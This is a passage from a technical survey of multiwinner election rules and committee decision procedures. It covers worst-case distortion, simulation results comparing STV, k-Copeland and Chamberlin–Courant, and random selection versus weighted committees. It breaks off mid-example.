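A committee with one left, one centrist and one right member gives left and right voters a satisfaction of 0.5, because the centrist member decides, and gives centrist voters 0.75. A committee of three centrists also gives left and right voters 0.5, but it gives centrist voters 1 because they always get their way. The mean is 0.583 for the mixed committee and 0.667 for the centrist one. Skowron considers this an exception, because proportional committees usually did better in simulations.

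### Finding the winners

An optimal rule is useful only if someone can work out who has won. Top-K requires only a count. For the other rules, a computer can try every committee if there are few seats. There are 1,140 ways to fill three seats from 20 candidates, but about 10²⁹ ways to fill 51 seats from 100.

Skowron and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for all weights that never increase from one member to the next and are not all equal, so probably no method can find the exact winners quickly in every large election. Counting all of a voter's approved members is easy, but leaving out just her least favourite member makes the problem hard.

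For weights that never increase, filling the seats one at a time guarantees at least 63% of the best possible score. No fast method can guarantee more for Chamberlin–Courant with approval ballots, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. A better guarantee is possible with rankings, because every voter gives high scores to many candidates. Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule*, show that the same method then guarantees a fraction 1 − 2/(K + 1) of the best score, where K is the number of seats. For 51 seats, this is about 96%.

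The median rule is much harder to approximate. The one-at-a-time method fails at the first step, since no single candidate can give anyone a majority. Skowron and colleagues also relate rules of this kind to a problem about networks. If every voter approves of exactly two candidates, each candidate can be drawn as a point and each voter as a line joining two points. When a voter needs two allies, the best committee is the set of K points with the most lines between them. Researchers know of no fast way to get reliably close to the best set in a large network. Adding candidates whom everybody approves of extends the comparison to larger committees in which voters need more than two allies.

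The K-median rule is also very hard to approximate in general, but its winner is easy to find if each voter approves of exactly K candidates. Each voter is then satisfied only by the committee on her ballot, so the winner is the committee that appears on the most ballots.

Top-K has a stronger guarantee when committee members are less predictable. With three seats and agreement probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first and third approvals each carry 92% of the weight of the second. Because Top-K maximises total approvals, it therefore achieves at least 92% of the best possible score. The guarantee falls to 47% at probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and disappears when members are perfectly predictable.

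Comparing two given committees is always easy, since it only requires computing each voter's satisfaction with both. A body that has narrowed the choice to a shortlist of committees can therefore find the best one quickly under any decision rule.

### Electing the decision rule too

Since the better decision rule depends on the ballots, Skowron suggests a *full multiwinner rule*, his term for a method that uses the ballots to elect both a committee and its decision rule. *Representative Committees of Peers* also chooses the committee and decision rule together, but judges each pair by its worst case over all possible preferences.

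The simplest rule that chooses both a committee and how it will decide is COMB, which applies when each voter has one known issue. It finds the median rule's committee and counts the voters whom that committee would satisfy by majority rule. It also finds the top-K committee and divides its total approvals by K, which gives the average number of voters that committee would satisfy under random dictatorship. COMB then chooses the committee and decision method with the higher number. In Skowron's first example, it chooses majority rule, which satisfies five voters rather than four. In the second, it chooses random dictatorship, which satisfies an average of 2⅔ voters rather than two. COMB never does worse than always using one of the two pairings, and sometimes does better.

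COMB considers only two decision rules. Skowron uses a linear programme, a standard method for maximising a sum under constraints, to find the best of all the rules that treat yes and no votes alike. For each committee, the programme chooses the probability R(a) that an issue passes when a members vote yes, requiring that more yes votes never make acceptance less likely. The full rule then picks the committee with the highest result. The printed programme also requires the values from R(1) to R(K) to add up to 1, which must be a mistake. With three members, treating yes and no alike already makes R(1) + R(2) equal to 1, so R(3) would have to be 0 and a proposal that all three supported would be certain to fail.

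Without that condition, the solution for three members is simple. Let n₀, n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the numbers of voters with zero, one, two and three allies. Total satisfaction is

n₀ + n₁ + (n₃ − n₀) × R(3) + (n₂ − n₁) × R(2),

where R(2) lies between 1/2 and R(3), and R(3) is at most 1. A sum of this form is always highest at a corner of the permitted range. There are three corners: majority rule, a coin toss on every issue, and a rule that follows unanimous votes and tosses a coin when the members are split.

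Random dictatorship has R(2) = 2/3, which is not a corner, so some other rule always does at least as well. Suppose 40 voters approve of all three members and 60 approve of exactly one.

| Decision rule | Expected number of voters satisfied |
|---|---|
| Majority | 40 |
| Coin toss | 50 |
| Random dictatorship | 60 |
| Follow unanimous votes, otherwise toss a coin | 70 |

Random dictatorship beats majority rule for a committee of three only when more voters have one ally on the committee than have two. A split vote is then more likely to go against a voter than for her, and a coin toss satisfies more voters on average than either rule. In Skowron's second example, a coin toss satisfies an average of three of the six voters, compared with 2⅔ under COMB.

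For larger committees, the best rule likewise follows the larger side if it has enough members and otherwise tosses a coin. The number required depends on the ballots.

Skowron proved that an optimal full rule exists when voters know the candidates' positions, but left open whether one exists when they know only agreement probabilities. The same programme seems to work there. If members vote independently, one can use the expected number of voters with a given number of allies in place of the actual number, and total satisfaction is still a simple sum of the R(a).

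A practical difficulty is that most bodies fix their decision rule long before an election. If the ballots could change that rule, voters would have a new reason to misstate their preferences. A party that expected to win two of the three seats would also object to losing its majority to a coin toss.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Jaworski and Skowron later wrote that the optimality results rest on strong assumptions about voters' utility. Some of the results depend on these assumptions more than others do.

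The match between top-K and random dictatorship is the most robust, provided the ballot scores are the voters' agreement probabilities. It holds for any number of issues and any pattern of agreement, even if members vote in blocs, because satisfaction under random dictatorship depends only on averages.

The median rule matches majority decisions only when each voter has one known issue. As in the earlier example, a voter who agrees with each member on three of her five issues may have a satisfaction of 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4. A ballot that records only how much she agrees with each candidate would be the same in all three cases.

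More detailed ballots would solve this problem. If candidates publish their positions and voters state what they want on each issue, each pair of a voter and an issue can count as a separate ballot, with a weight of 1/5 if the voter has five issues. The median rule is again optimal for majority decisions when applied to these ballots. But this works only if the issues are known before the election.

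The weights for unpredictable members also require members to vote independently of one another. Voters don't have to be independent, because correlations between them don't change the expected value of total satisfaction, which is a sum. But members of the same party often make the same unexpected choices. In the election with 66, 33 and one voters, assume agreement probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and suppose that a, b and c always vote together. Then a and b decide every vote, so total satisfaction is 59.6 whether c or d gets the third seat, and c loses its advantage of 6.3 over d.

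The best election rule can also depend on whether voters' satisfaction is simply added up or first passed through a concave function, such as the square root. With one known issue and majority decisions, this choice makes no difference, because each voter's satisfaction is either 0 or 1 and a concave function can't change which committee satisfies the most voters. Under random dictatorship, satisfaction takes intermediate values, so the choice does matter. Summing the square roots of satisfaction gives weights for three seats in the ratio 1 to 0.41 to 0.32, close to PAV's 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If members will decide matters individually, a designer who values equality therefore has a reason to use a proportional rule, while one who only wants the highest total should use top-K.

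## Testing election rules when the future issues are unknown

Under majority decisions, the median rule is guaranteed to elect the best committee only if voters know the issues in advance, but most parliaments decide questions that nobody had in mind on election day. Jaworski and Skowron therefore study how well election rules perform when ballots contain no information about specific issues.

The election rule uses only the voters' rankings of the candidates. Voters rank candidates by how many issues they agree with them on, and break ties however they like. The rankings don't show which issues a voter and a candidate agree on, but the committee's majority decisions depend on this.

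*Distortion* measures how much satisfaction voters can lose because of this missing information. In a single election, we compare voters' total satisfaction with the best possible committee to their total satisfaction with the committee the rule elects, dividing the first by the second. The rule's distortion is the highest value this ratio can reach in any election. A rule that always elects the best committee has a distortion of 1. If ties allow a rule to elect several committees, Jaworski and Skowron use the worst of them.

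### One voter and five candidates

Without restrictions on the voters' and candidates' positions, every election rule has infinite distortion. Jaworski and Skowron prove this for three seats with a single voter, who wants a yes on all three issues. The five candidates have these positions:

| Candidate | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | No |
| b | No | Yes | No |
| c | No | No | Yes |
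| d | No | No | Yes |
| e | No | No | Yes |

Each candidate agrees with the voter on exactly one issue, so she could rank them in any order. The proof goes as follows:

1. Given one ballot that ranks five candidates, an election rule picks the candidates in three particular positions, such as the top three.
2. Since any order is possible, there is an election in which a, b and c occupy those positions.
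3. The rule then elects a, b and c. Two of them vote no on each issue, so the voter loses all three decisions.
4. A committee of c, d and e would have accepted issue 3, which would give her a satisfaction of 1/3.
5. The ratio is 1/3 divided by 0, so the distortion is infinite.

The proof doesn't depend on ties. We can replace each issue with ten similar ones and let the five candidates agree with the voter on 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 issues, in any order, with each candidate's agreements confined to the ten issues that replace the one they agreed on before. The voter now has a strict ranking. A committee of a, b and c still rejects everything, because no two of them agree with her on the same issue. A committee of c, d and e would give her at least six of the decisions she wants.

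Electing the voter's favourite doesn't solve the problem either. In a second construction, one candidate agrees with her on all 100 issues and four others agree with her on about half of them, three on the first 50 and one on the last 50. The best committee consists of the perfect candidate and one candidate of each other kind, because on every issue two of its three members then agree with her. But a rule has no basis for choosing among the four others, so it may elect two who agree with her on the first 50. These two outvote the perfect candidate on the last 50, and her satisfaction is 0.5 instead of 1. In a similar construction with 31 seats, the best committee is about 16 times as good as the elected one.

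A lottery would avoid the worst outcome in the five-candidate example, since seven of the ten possible committees accept issue 3. *Representative Committees of Peers* studies the guarantees that randomly drawn committees can offer.

### Why better ballots about candidates don't help

Distortion can be much lower if voters care about the members themselves. *The Metric Distortion of Multiwinner Voting* (2022) treats voters and candidates as points in a space and judges a committee by each voter's distance from her q-th closest member. If q is at least half the number of seats, some rules keep the total of these distances within three times the lowest possible, according to *Distortion of Multi-Winner Elections on the Line Metric* (2024). When q = (K + 1)/2, the q-th closest member is the voter's middle member, whom the median rule also counts.

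In the five-candidate example, all the candidates are equally far from the voter, so every committee scores the same on distance and no rule can choose a worse one by that measure. But the committees make different decisions. Distances don't show whether the members who partly agree with a voter agree on the same issues.

More detailed ballots lower distortion in models of this kind. In *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026), voters use t thresholds to sort candidates into levels of approval. For small committees of fixed size, the lowest distortion that a rule without a lottery can achieve grows in proportion to m^(1/t), where m is the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, m^(1/t) is 100 for one threshold, 10 for two and about 3 for four.

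But such ballots would make no difference in the five-candidate example. Even if the voter reported her exact rate of agreement with each candidate, she would give all five the same score of 1/3, so only a ballot that included the issues could help.

### Two opposed camps

Since every rule fails in the general case, Jaworski and Skowron turn to a simpler case. Every voter and candidate belongs to one of two camps, which disagree with each other on every issue and have no internal disagreements. The camp with a majority of the seats wins every decision, so only its members are satisfied. A rule can fail only by giving the smaller camp a majority of the seats, and its distortion is the largest possible ratio of the larger camp's size to the smaller's when this happens.

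The last column of the table applies the formulas to 500 voters, 100 candidates and 31 seats.

| Election rule | Distortion with n voters, m candidates and K seats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| k-Copeland | 1 | 1 |
| STV | Up to 3, approaching 1 as K and n/K grow | At most about 1.06 |
| k-Borda | (4m − K − 3)/(K + 3) | About 10.8 |
| SNTV and Chamberlin–Courant | n − 1 | 499 |

k-Copeland always elects the best committee here. Everyone in the larger camp prefers each of its candidates to each candidate of the smaller camp, so the larger camp's candidates win all these head-to-head comparisons. If the smaller camp has s candidates, even the weakest candidate of the larger camp has at least s points. The strongest candidate of the smaller camp can beat only the s − 1 others from her own camp. The larger camp's candidates therefore fill the seats first.

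STV comes close to a distortion of 3 only when there are many seats and fewer than two voters per seat. Jaworski and Skowron round the quota down, so with 61 voters and 31 seats, a candidate needs only one ballot to win a seat. If the 16 voters in the smaller group each have a different favourite, those favourites can win 16 seats, a majority, and the 16 voters prevail over the other 45. With hundreds of voters per seat, rounding the quota hardly matters.

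k-Borda can fail when the larger camp has few candidates. Suppose 50 voters face 10, and the committee has three seats. The larger camp has two candidates, b1 and b2, and the smaller camp has eight. All 50 voters rank b1 first and b2 second, followed by a1 and a2 in either order, half of them each way. The ten voters of the smaller camp put a1 and a2 at the top, also half each way, and b1 and b2 at the bottom. The Borda scores are 460 for b1, 410 each for a1 and a2, and 400 for b2. The smaller camp wins two of the three seats and therefore every decision.

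The smaller camp's voters greatly lower b2's Borda score by ranking her behind eight of their own candidates, while the larger camp's voters can rank her only just ahead of a1 and a2. If both camps have the same number of candidates, the distortion of k-Borda stays below 3.

Chamberlin–Courant fails because it scores a committee only by each voter's favourite member. Suppose 99 of 100 voters share one favourite and the remaining voter has another. Once both favourites have seats, no further member can raise the committee's score, so the rule fills the other seats arbitrarily. They may all go to the lone voter's camp, whose members then decide every majority vote. SNTV fails on the same ballots because the remaining candidates all tie with no first-place votes.

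A better tie-break wouldn't solve this. Suppose 98 voters share one favourite and the two voters in the smaller camp each have a different one. With three seats, both rules must elect all three favourites, so the two voters get every decision they want and the other 98 get none. Monroe's distortion also grows in proportion to the number of voters. Jaworski and Skowron construct three-seat elections in which two voters prevail over everyone else.

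### Centrists or a balanced committee

Distortion describes how a rule performs in its worst election, which may be very rare. To find out what usually happens, researchers have to assume something about how opinions vary.

Skowron gives an example with equal groups of left-wing, centrist and right-wing voters. The groups and their issues lie at 0, 1/2 and 1 on a line, and a candidate accepts an issue with probability one minus her distance from it. Mean satisfaction was 0.583 with one committee member from each group and 0.667 with three centrists. Skowron prints 1/2 as the probability that a right-wing candidate accepts the right-wing issue and that a centrist accepts the centrist one. Both must be misprints for 1, because his satisfaction figures are correct only if both are 1.

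The centrists' advantage almost disappears in a larger committee. Left-wing and right-wing members each reject the centrist issue half the time. With 51 seats split equally among the three groups, the issue fails only if at least 26 of the 34 left-wing and right-wing members reject it, which has a probability of about 0.0015. Mean satisfaction is then 0.666 for the balanced committee, compared with 0.667 for a committee of 51 centrists. The problem in this example is therefore mostly limited to very small committees.

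### Voters on a line

To test more varied opinions, Skowron scattered 500 voters and 500 candidates evenly at random along a line from 0 to 1. The simulation had these steps:

1. Each voter had one issue, located at her own position.
2. Each issue had a random value p between 1.5 and 2.5. A person at distance d from the issue accepted it with probability 1 − p × d, so a higher p made it less popular.
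3. The election rules used scores that were proportional to one minus the distance between voter and candidate.
4. Every committee decided every issue, and each voter's satisfaction was the share of decisions that matched her preferences.
5. Skowron repeated the experiment 500 times and averaged each voter's satisfaction.

He compared 51-member committees elected under top-K, PAV and Chamberlin–Courant. For PAV and Chamberlin–Courant, he filled the seats one at a time. He also included a single centrist representative and a referendum among all the voters. The committees decided either by majority or by random dictatorship.

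When committees decided by majority, the PAV committee was better for voters at every point on the line than the single representative. The elected committees and the referendum had almost the same total satisfaction but distributed it differently. Top-K and PAV favoured voters near the centre, while Chamberlin–Courant treated voters along the line more equally. Majority rule gave higher satisfaction on average than random dictatorship.

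Skowron then left out issues about which a voter was nearly indifferent, meaning that her probability of accepting them was between 0.4 and 0.6. With these issues excluded, Chamberlin–Courant gave 4% more total satisfaction than top-K. A committee of centrists may do well on a simple count partly because the count includes many decisions that voters hardly care about.

Real opinions don't fit neatly on a line, so Skowron also used PrefLib, a public library of more than 300 preference datasets. He kept those with at least 15 voters and 20 candidates. The datasets contain rankings but no issues, so he created one issue for each voter. Another voter's distance from that issue depended on how many pairs of candidates the two voters ranked in opposite orders, and a candidate's distance depended on her place in the first voter's ranking. He scaled the distances to average 1/2 and drew p between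 0 and 3.

The results were similar, except that Chamberlin–Courant now also had the highest total satisfaction. This suggests that its success doesn't require opinions to lie on a line. But only the rankings are real, and Skowron assumed that people with similar rankings would also vote alike on issues. Low values of p make the committees look more alike than they are. At p = 0, for example, everyone accepts everything and every committee scores 1.

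### Electorates with and without camps

Jaworski and Skowron simulated 500 elections for each type of electorate, with 500 voters, 100 candidates, 100 issues and mostly 31 seats. Every committee decided by majority. The simulations measured total satisfaction and the logarithmic criterion, which favours an even distribution of satisfaction.

In an electorate without structure, each person's position on each issue is a coin toss. In an electorate with structure, people belong to camps, and every camp has a typical position on each issue. Each person's loyalty is the probability that she takes her camp's position on any given issue, and it is drawn at random between a minimum ξ and 1. At ξ = 1 everyone always follows their camp, and at ξ = 0.5 people follow it 75% of the time on average.

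With two camps, the camps' typical positions are opposite on every issue. Jaworski and Skowron tried equal camps of 250 voters and unequal ones of 350 and 150, with 50 candidates in each camp. With three, five or ten camps, they drew the sizes and typical positions at random, so any two camps agree on about half the issues. The best of the rules they plotted were as follows.

| Electorate | Total satisfaction | Logarithmic criterion |
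|---|---|---|
| No structure | k-Copeland | STV |
| Two strongly opposed camps | k-Copeland | STV |
| Less extreme division | STV | STV |
| Three or more camps | STV | STV |

SNTV had the lowest total satisfaction in electorates that had no structure or were split into two strongly opposed camps. A version of Monroe that fills seats one at a time performed almost exactly like STV, and k-Borda performed almost exactly like k-Copeland. k-Borda's worst case is much worse than k-Copeland's, but it occurs only when the larger camp has few candidates, which never happened in these simulations.

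The ranking of the rules also held when voters cared more about some issues than others. Jaworski and Skowron tested this with two random distributions of importance and with a version in which each voter cared about only 10 of the 100 issues. Committees of 11 gave similar results to committees of 31.

The published plots show total satisfaction as a share of perfect satisfaction, in which every voter wins every decision. Their axes run from 0.47 to 0.59 for two equal camps, 0.63 to 0.79 for three camps and 0.60 to 0.72 for five. Jaworski and Skowron didn't use the best possible committee as the standard because finding it can take impractically long to compute.

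A referendum on each issue is an easier standard, since no committee can do better when all issues count equally. In an unstructured electorate of 500, issues split the voters almost evenly, so referendums would give a mean satisfaction of only about 0.518. The maximum mean satisfaction is no higher for two equal camps whose members are equally loyal. Always siding with the minority would still give about 0.482. In these electorates k-Copeland can therefore lead by a few hundredths at most, and a body that chose STV instead would lose little.

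### Why the number of camps matters

When voters fall into three or more camps, the majority can consist of different people on each issue. A proportional rule can therefore give the highest total satisfaction, even though it gives seats to minorities.

Suppose 100 voters are divided into camps A (40 voters), B (35) and C (25), and there are four issues. Everyone agrees on the first issue, and on each of the other three a different camp opposes the other two. Any two camps therefore agree on two of the four issues. Each voter ranks her own camp's candidates first and has no reason to prefer either of the other camps, so assume that these ties split evenly.

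Every A candidate then beats every B candidate head to head by 52.5 votes to 47.5 and every C candidate by 57.5 to 42.5. If camp A has enough candidates, k-Copeland gives it every seat. A proportional rule gives the camps roughly 40%, 35% and 25% of the seats, so any two camps together have a majority. The number of voters who get the decision they want is as follows.

| Issue | Committee from A only | Proportional committee |
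|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | 100 | 100 |
| A against B and C | 40 | 60 |
| B against A and C | 65 | 65 |
| C against A and B | 75 | 75 |
| Average | 70 | 75 |

The proportional committee makes the same decisions as a referendum would. The committee from A sides with a minority whenever B and C agree with each other but not with A. It matches the preferences of A's voters on all four decisions and those of everyone else on only two, so the proportional committee also scores better on the logarithmic criterion.

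When voters form two camps, the larger one is the majority on every issue, so a committee drawn entirely from it decides as a referendum would. A proportional committee usually does too, but if the camps are almost equal in size, rounding or a few disloyal members can reverse its decision.

This explanation fits the simulations by Elkind and colleagues, in which STV spread the seats across the range of opinion. They judged STV excellent for electing parliaments, and even better than the Monroe rule.

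When voters don't form camps, a proportional rule has no groups to represent, and the best candidates are those who happen to side with the majority on slightly more issues than others do. k-Copeland and k-Borda use every voter's whole ranking to find these candidates, while STV relies mainly on the top of each ballot. This probably explains why k-Copeland and k-Borda do slightly better in unstructured electorates.

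### Two verdicts on Chamberlin–Courant

Chamberlin–Courant had the best average results in Skowron's PrefLib simulations, but its worst-case distortion with two camps is as high as possible. Jaworski and Skowron don't report simulations of this rule, so the papers don't test it on the same electorates.

The variety of voters' opinions also matters. On Skowron's line, voters' positions all differ slightly, so an extra member almost always gives somebody a closer representative. The rule spreads 51 members along the whole line, and because the voters are spread evenly too, the committee is close to proportional. But if everyone in a camp has the same favourite, a second member from that camp adds nothing to the score, however large the camp is.

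Uneven electorates fall between these extremes. Suppose voters are evenly spread within each third of the line, but 60% of them are in the middle third and 20% in each of the others. If a third contains v voters and s evenly spaced members, the average distance from a voter to the nearest member is proportional to 1/s, so the total distance for that third is proportional to v/s. The sum over all three thirds is lowest when each third has seats in proportion to the square root of its number of voters. The middle third then gets about 46% of the seats, so 60% of the voters get less than half the committee.

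Skowron's results support Chamberlin–Courant when opinions are varied and no large group has nearly identical views. If a body has disciplined parties or large blocs, STV is safer because it gives larger blocs more seats.

### Other simulations and other measures

*Flexible representative democracy* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2024) uses a similar model but measures how often a committee sides with the majority of voters. It compares seven election rules, including a random draw, in electorates of 501 voters whose preferences are set by coin toss, and averages the results of 10,000 elections for each setting. A random committee sides with the majority half the time.

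With 60 candidates, 21 seats and few issues, the best rules, including approval voting, Borda and a sequential version of PAV, elected committees that decided 70–80% of issues as the majority wanted. As the number of issues rose to 150, the rules converged at around 60%. Adding more candidates helped, but never brought the figure above 65%. A candidate can agree with the majority on many unrelated issues only by luck, and this becomes less likely as the number of issues grows.

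These percentages exaggerate the differences in satisfaction. When coin tosses determine the preferences of 501 voters, the majority averages only 51.8% of them, so a committee that sides with the majority 60% of the time gives a mean satisfaction of about 0.504, compared with 0.5 for a random committee.

The two measures can also differ greatly in the worst case. In one of Abramowitz and Mattei's examples, five voters face three issues. Two voters want a yes on all of them, and each of the other three wants a yes on a different one, so every issue has the support of three voters. But those last three prefer a candidate who always votes no to one who always votes yes, because they agree with her on two issues out of three. If she wins the only seat, she votes against the majority on every issue, yet the voters' mean satisfaction is 0.4, compared with 0.6 if her rival wins.

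Abramowitz and Mattei also varied the candidates. In one set of elections, each voter supported the generally more popular side of an issue with probability 0.6. Under every rule, the committee agreed with the majority more often when candidates were more likely to support that side. Changing the candidates' probability from 0.6 to 0.4 changed the rules' scores a lot but left their order much the same. Who decides to stand can therefore affect how often the committee agrees with the majority more than the choice of rule does.

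Other studies measure how close a parliament is to the centre of opinion. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) compared ten electoral systems in eight electorates, with opinions on an economic and a social axis. It defined the centre as the point with the lowest total distance to all voters. In a fragmented electorate, the average position of the members elected under two proportional systems was 0.01 from this point, but the median member was 0.16 away.

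Mukherjee finds the median member by ordering legislators on the economic axis alone, so that member's social views could be almost anything. He recommends using the average position for fragmented parliaments. But neither the median nor the average shows what a parliament would decide. In the example with three camps, the proportional committee follows the majority every time because different pairs of camps win different issues, and no single position can describe those changing majorities.

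All these models assume that each issue is independent of the others and that representatives vote according to their known views. *Democracy on Rugged Landscapes* (Nunley, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, 100 citizens live under 25 laws, and each citizen has 25 fixed personal traits. How much a law benefits a citizen may depend on other laws and on her traits. In each round, five randomly chosen candidates offer platforms covering four of the laws, and the winner's platform takes effect.

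A candidate proposes either what would be best for the voters most like her or what would be best for herself. Voters may choose a candidate for her platform, her similarity to them, or a mixture of the two. Nunley tested nine voting rules, running each combination of settings 500 times.

Score voting, which adds up how much each voter values each candidate, came first or close to it in most settings. Plurality did best when voters chose candidates who resembled them and at least some candidates served their constituents. When all candidates served themselves, the rules had no consistent ranking. In one setting with moderately complex laws, the best rule gave citizens an average benefit of 3.45 with public-spirited candidates and 2.04 with self-interested ones.

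Each round of Nunley's model elects one person, not a committee, and he measures benefits rather than how often decisions match voters' preferences. His results therefore don't show whether STV would keep its lead over k-Copeland. But they suggest that a comparison of election rules may mean little if representatives ignore what voters elected them for.

### How to run a test

A body that wants to choose an election rule can run a similar simulation for its own circumstances:

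1. **Fix the rules of the committee.** Set the number of seats and the decision rule, because both affect which election rule is best. Use an odd number of seats for majority decisions or specify how to break ties.
2. **Create several electorates.** Include at least two opposed camps, three or more camps, and no structure. If possible, also use real answers to policy questionnaires, which some voting-advice websites collect from both voters and parties. Vary the number of candidates separately from the number of voters in each camp, since k-Borda can fail when a large camp has few candidates.
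3. **Generate the ballots.** Derive each voter's ranking or approvals from her agreement with the candidates, but don't give the election rules any information about individual issues. Repeat the test with some errors in the ballots, because real voters don't know exactly how often they agree with each candidate.
4. **Elect the committees.** Run every rule on the same simulated elections. Record the STV quota, how ties are broken, and whether Chamberlin–Courant and PAV find the exact winners or fill the seats one at a time.
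5. **Decide the issues.** Have each committee vote on every issue, and calculate each voter's satisfaction from the decisions. If some issues matter more to her, weight them accordingly.
6. **Add benchmarks.** Include a referendum on every issue, a randomly drawn committee and a single representative. If the referendum scores 0.52 and the random committee 0.50, there is little for any election rule to gain.
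7. **Check the program on known cases.** With two identical-minded camps, k-Copeland must always satisfy the larger one. In the example with camps of 40, 35 and 25, a proportional committee must satisfy 75 voters on average.
8. **Measure the uncertainty.** If a rule's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 between elections, the average of 500 elections still has a standard error of about 0.002. Comparing two rules election by election usually gives a more precise result, because both face the same voters and candidates.
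9. **Change the assumptions one at a time.** Try different numbers of seats and issues, less loyal members and members who vote as a bloc. If the best rule changes, find out which assumption is closest to the real body before choosing.

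## Comparing elected committees with random selection and weighted votes

*Sortition* selects committee members at random instead of by election. Ancient Athens chose 1,000 of its 1,100 magistrates this way. Elections and lotteries both have many defenders, but Revel, Boehmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Selecting Representative Bodies* that principled comparisons between such methods are rare.

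One comparison comes from *Representative Committees of Peers*, by Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz. In their model, voters pick a committee from among themselves. The cost of a decision is the number of voters who disagree with it, so a referendum on every issue has the lowest possible cost. The *cost ratio* is the committee's expected cost divided by the cost of the referendums, and a ratio of 1 is the best possible.

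A high cost ratio can correspond to a small loss in satisfaction. If 1% of voters disagree with the result of a referendum and 2% disagree with the committee's decision, the ratio is 2, but mean satisfaction falls only from 0.99 to 0.98.

### From one random member to a thousand

Suppose a share p of the voters is in the minority on an issue. A referendum leaves a share p dissatisfied. If a committee sides with the minority with probability w, it leaves an expected share of p + w(1 − 2p) dissatisfied, so the cost ratio is

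1 + w(1 − 2p)/p.

A single random member belongs to the minority with probability p. Setting w = p gives a ratio of 2 − 2p, which approaches 2 as the minority shrinks.

A committee of three sides with the minority if at least two of its members belong to it. In a large electorate this has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or p²(3 − 2p), and the ratio is

1 + p(3 − 2p)(1 − 2p).

This reaches its maximum of 1.316 when p is about 0.226. The committee then satisfies about 70% of voters on average, compared with 77% for a referendum.

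The number of issues doesn't change these worst cases. The ratio over many issues can't be higher than the ratio on the worst single issue, and the two are equal if all the issues are like the worst one.

Meir and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 1 + 3.639/√K for a committee of K random members. The table compares this bound with the true worst case in a large electorate, which follows from the first formula above.

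| Random members | Proved bound | Worst-case cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.64 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.10 | 1.316 |
| 100 | 1.364 | About 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.115 | About 1.01 |

The excess over 1 shrinks with the square root of K, as the bound implies, but the bound is about ten times too loose for large committees.

With 1,000 members, the worst case is a split of about 51.2% to 48.8%. The committee then sides with the minority about 22% of the time, but mean satisfaction falls only from 0.512 to 0.507. With a larger majority, siding with the minority reduces satisfaction more, but the committee hardly ever does it. The result resembles Condorcet's jury theorem, with the majority's preference in place of the correct answer. Unlike the jury theorem, which requires one side to have a clear lead, this bound also covers near ties.

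The guarantee applies to the average over all possible draws, so in every electorate some committee does at least as well as that average. Finding it may require knowing what the voters want on each issue.

### How many members to draw

Larger committees make better decisions but take up more people's time. Let c be the burden of finding out what one person wants on one issue, measured in dissatisfied voters. If c is 10, asking one more person is as bad as leaving ten more voters dissatisfied with the decision.

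With n voters and a committee of K members, the committee's extra cost on each issue is at most proportional to n/√K, and asking the members costs c for each one, or c × K. The total is lowest when K is on the order of (n/c)^(2/3), so if the electorate is eight times as large, the best committee size is about four times as large.

This size guards against the worst possible split on every issue. If all splits between unanimity and a tie are equally likely, few votes are close, and the extra cost shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The best size then grows only with the square root of n/c. In the lottery model mentioned with the jury theorem, it likewise grows with the square root of the population. For a million voters, the approximate sizes are as follows.

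| Cost of asking one person (c) | Best size for the worst split | Best size if all splits are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | 500 |
| 10 | 420 | 160 |
| 100 | 90 | 50 |

### Weighting members by their followers

Random selection uses no information from voters about the committee's members. One way to use such information is to let each voter give one unit of voting weight to the member whose views are closest to hers. If several members are equally close, she divides it among them.

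With a single issue, this works almost perfectly. One member from the majority side is enough, because everyone on that side gives her their weight. The committee errs only if all its members come from the minority, which happens with probability at most p^K. For three members, the worst-case ratio falls from 1.316 to 1.037. But a voter who picks the closest member on a single issue has in effect voted on that issue, so the weighted vote amounts to a referendum.

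With several issues, the method still reproduces a referendum if every voter can find a member who shares all her views. The number of possible combinations of views rises from four with two issues to about a million with 20. For m similar but unrelated issues, the guarantee proved by Meir and colleagues is useful only when K is well above (2m)^m, which is 16 for two issues and 100,000 for five.

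When there are many issues, weights can make decisions worse. Consider a large electorate with two groups:

- **A scattered group** has 75% of the voters. Each of them disagrees with the majority on a random 10% of the issues.
- **A bloc** has the other 25%. Its members agree with one another on everything and disagree with the majority on the same 9% of the issues.

Over many issues, two scattered voters disagree about 18% of the time, but a scattered voter and a bloc member disagree only 17.2% of the time. If the committee includes anyone from the bloc, nearly all the scattered voters outside the committee choose that member as their closest representative. The bloc then has most of the voting weight and decides every issue, including the 9% on which most voters disagree with it.

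| Who decides | Share of issues on which the average voter loses |
|---|---|
| Referendum | 9.75% |
| 11 random members with equal votes | 10.1% |
| Weighted committee with a bloc member | 12.9% |

A weighted committee of 11 includes at least one bloc member about 96% of the time. Each scattered voter chooses sensibly, but their combined choices remove the variety that would have cancelled out their unusual views.

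In the limiting case of this construction, Meir and colleagues have voters in both groups disagree with the majority very rarely and at almost the same rate. When the bloc decides, each scattered voter loses about twice as often as under referendums, and bloc members never lose. With 75% of voters in the scattered group, the cost ratio for a committee of K members approaches 3/2 − ½(3/4)^K, which is 9/8 for one member and rises towards 3/2 as the committee grows. As the scattered group's share increases further, the ratio for a large committee approaches 2, which is no better than one random member.

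Random members with equal votes are safer. The proved bound falls below 9/8 at about 850 members, though under the exact formula the crossing point is only 13. Equal votes also give voters no reason to misstate their views, since nobody can influence the draw. With weighted votes, voters may misstate their views to shift weight between members.

### Why overall agreement may not identify better members

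Meir and colleagues prove that no method using only the distances between voters has a better worst case than random selection if the committee decides each issue separately. The distance between two voters is the number of issues on which they disagree. Such a method might, for example, elect people who agree with many others or divide each voter's weight among several members. The theorem covers any election in which voters rank one another by overall agreement, including the election rules in the simulations above if the voters themselves are the candidates.

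An example with five voters and ten issues shows why. Each possible pair of voters is in the minority on exactly one issue.

1. Any two voters disagree on exactly six of the ten issues. All distances are equal, so they give no reason to prefer one voter to another.
2. A committee of three sides with the minority when both minority voters are on it. Three pairs can be formed from its members, so this happens on three issues.
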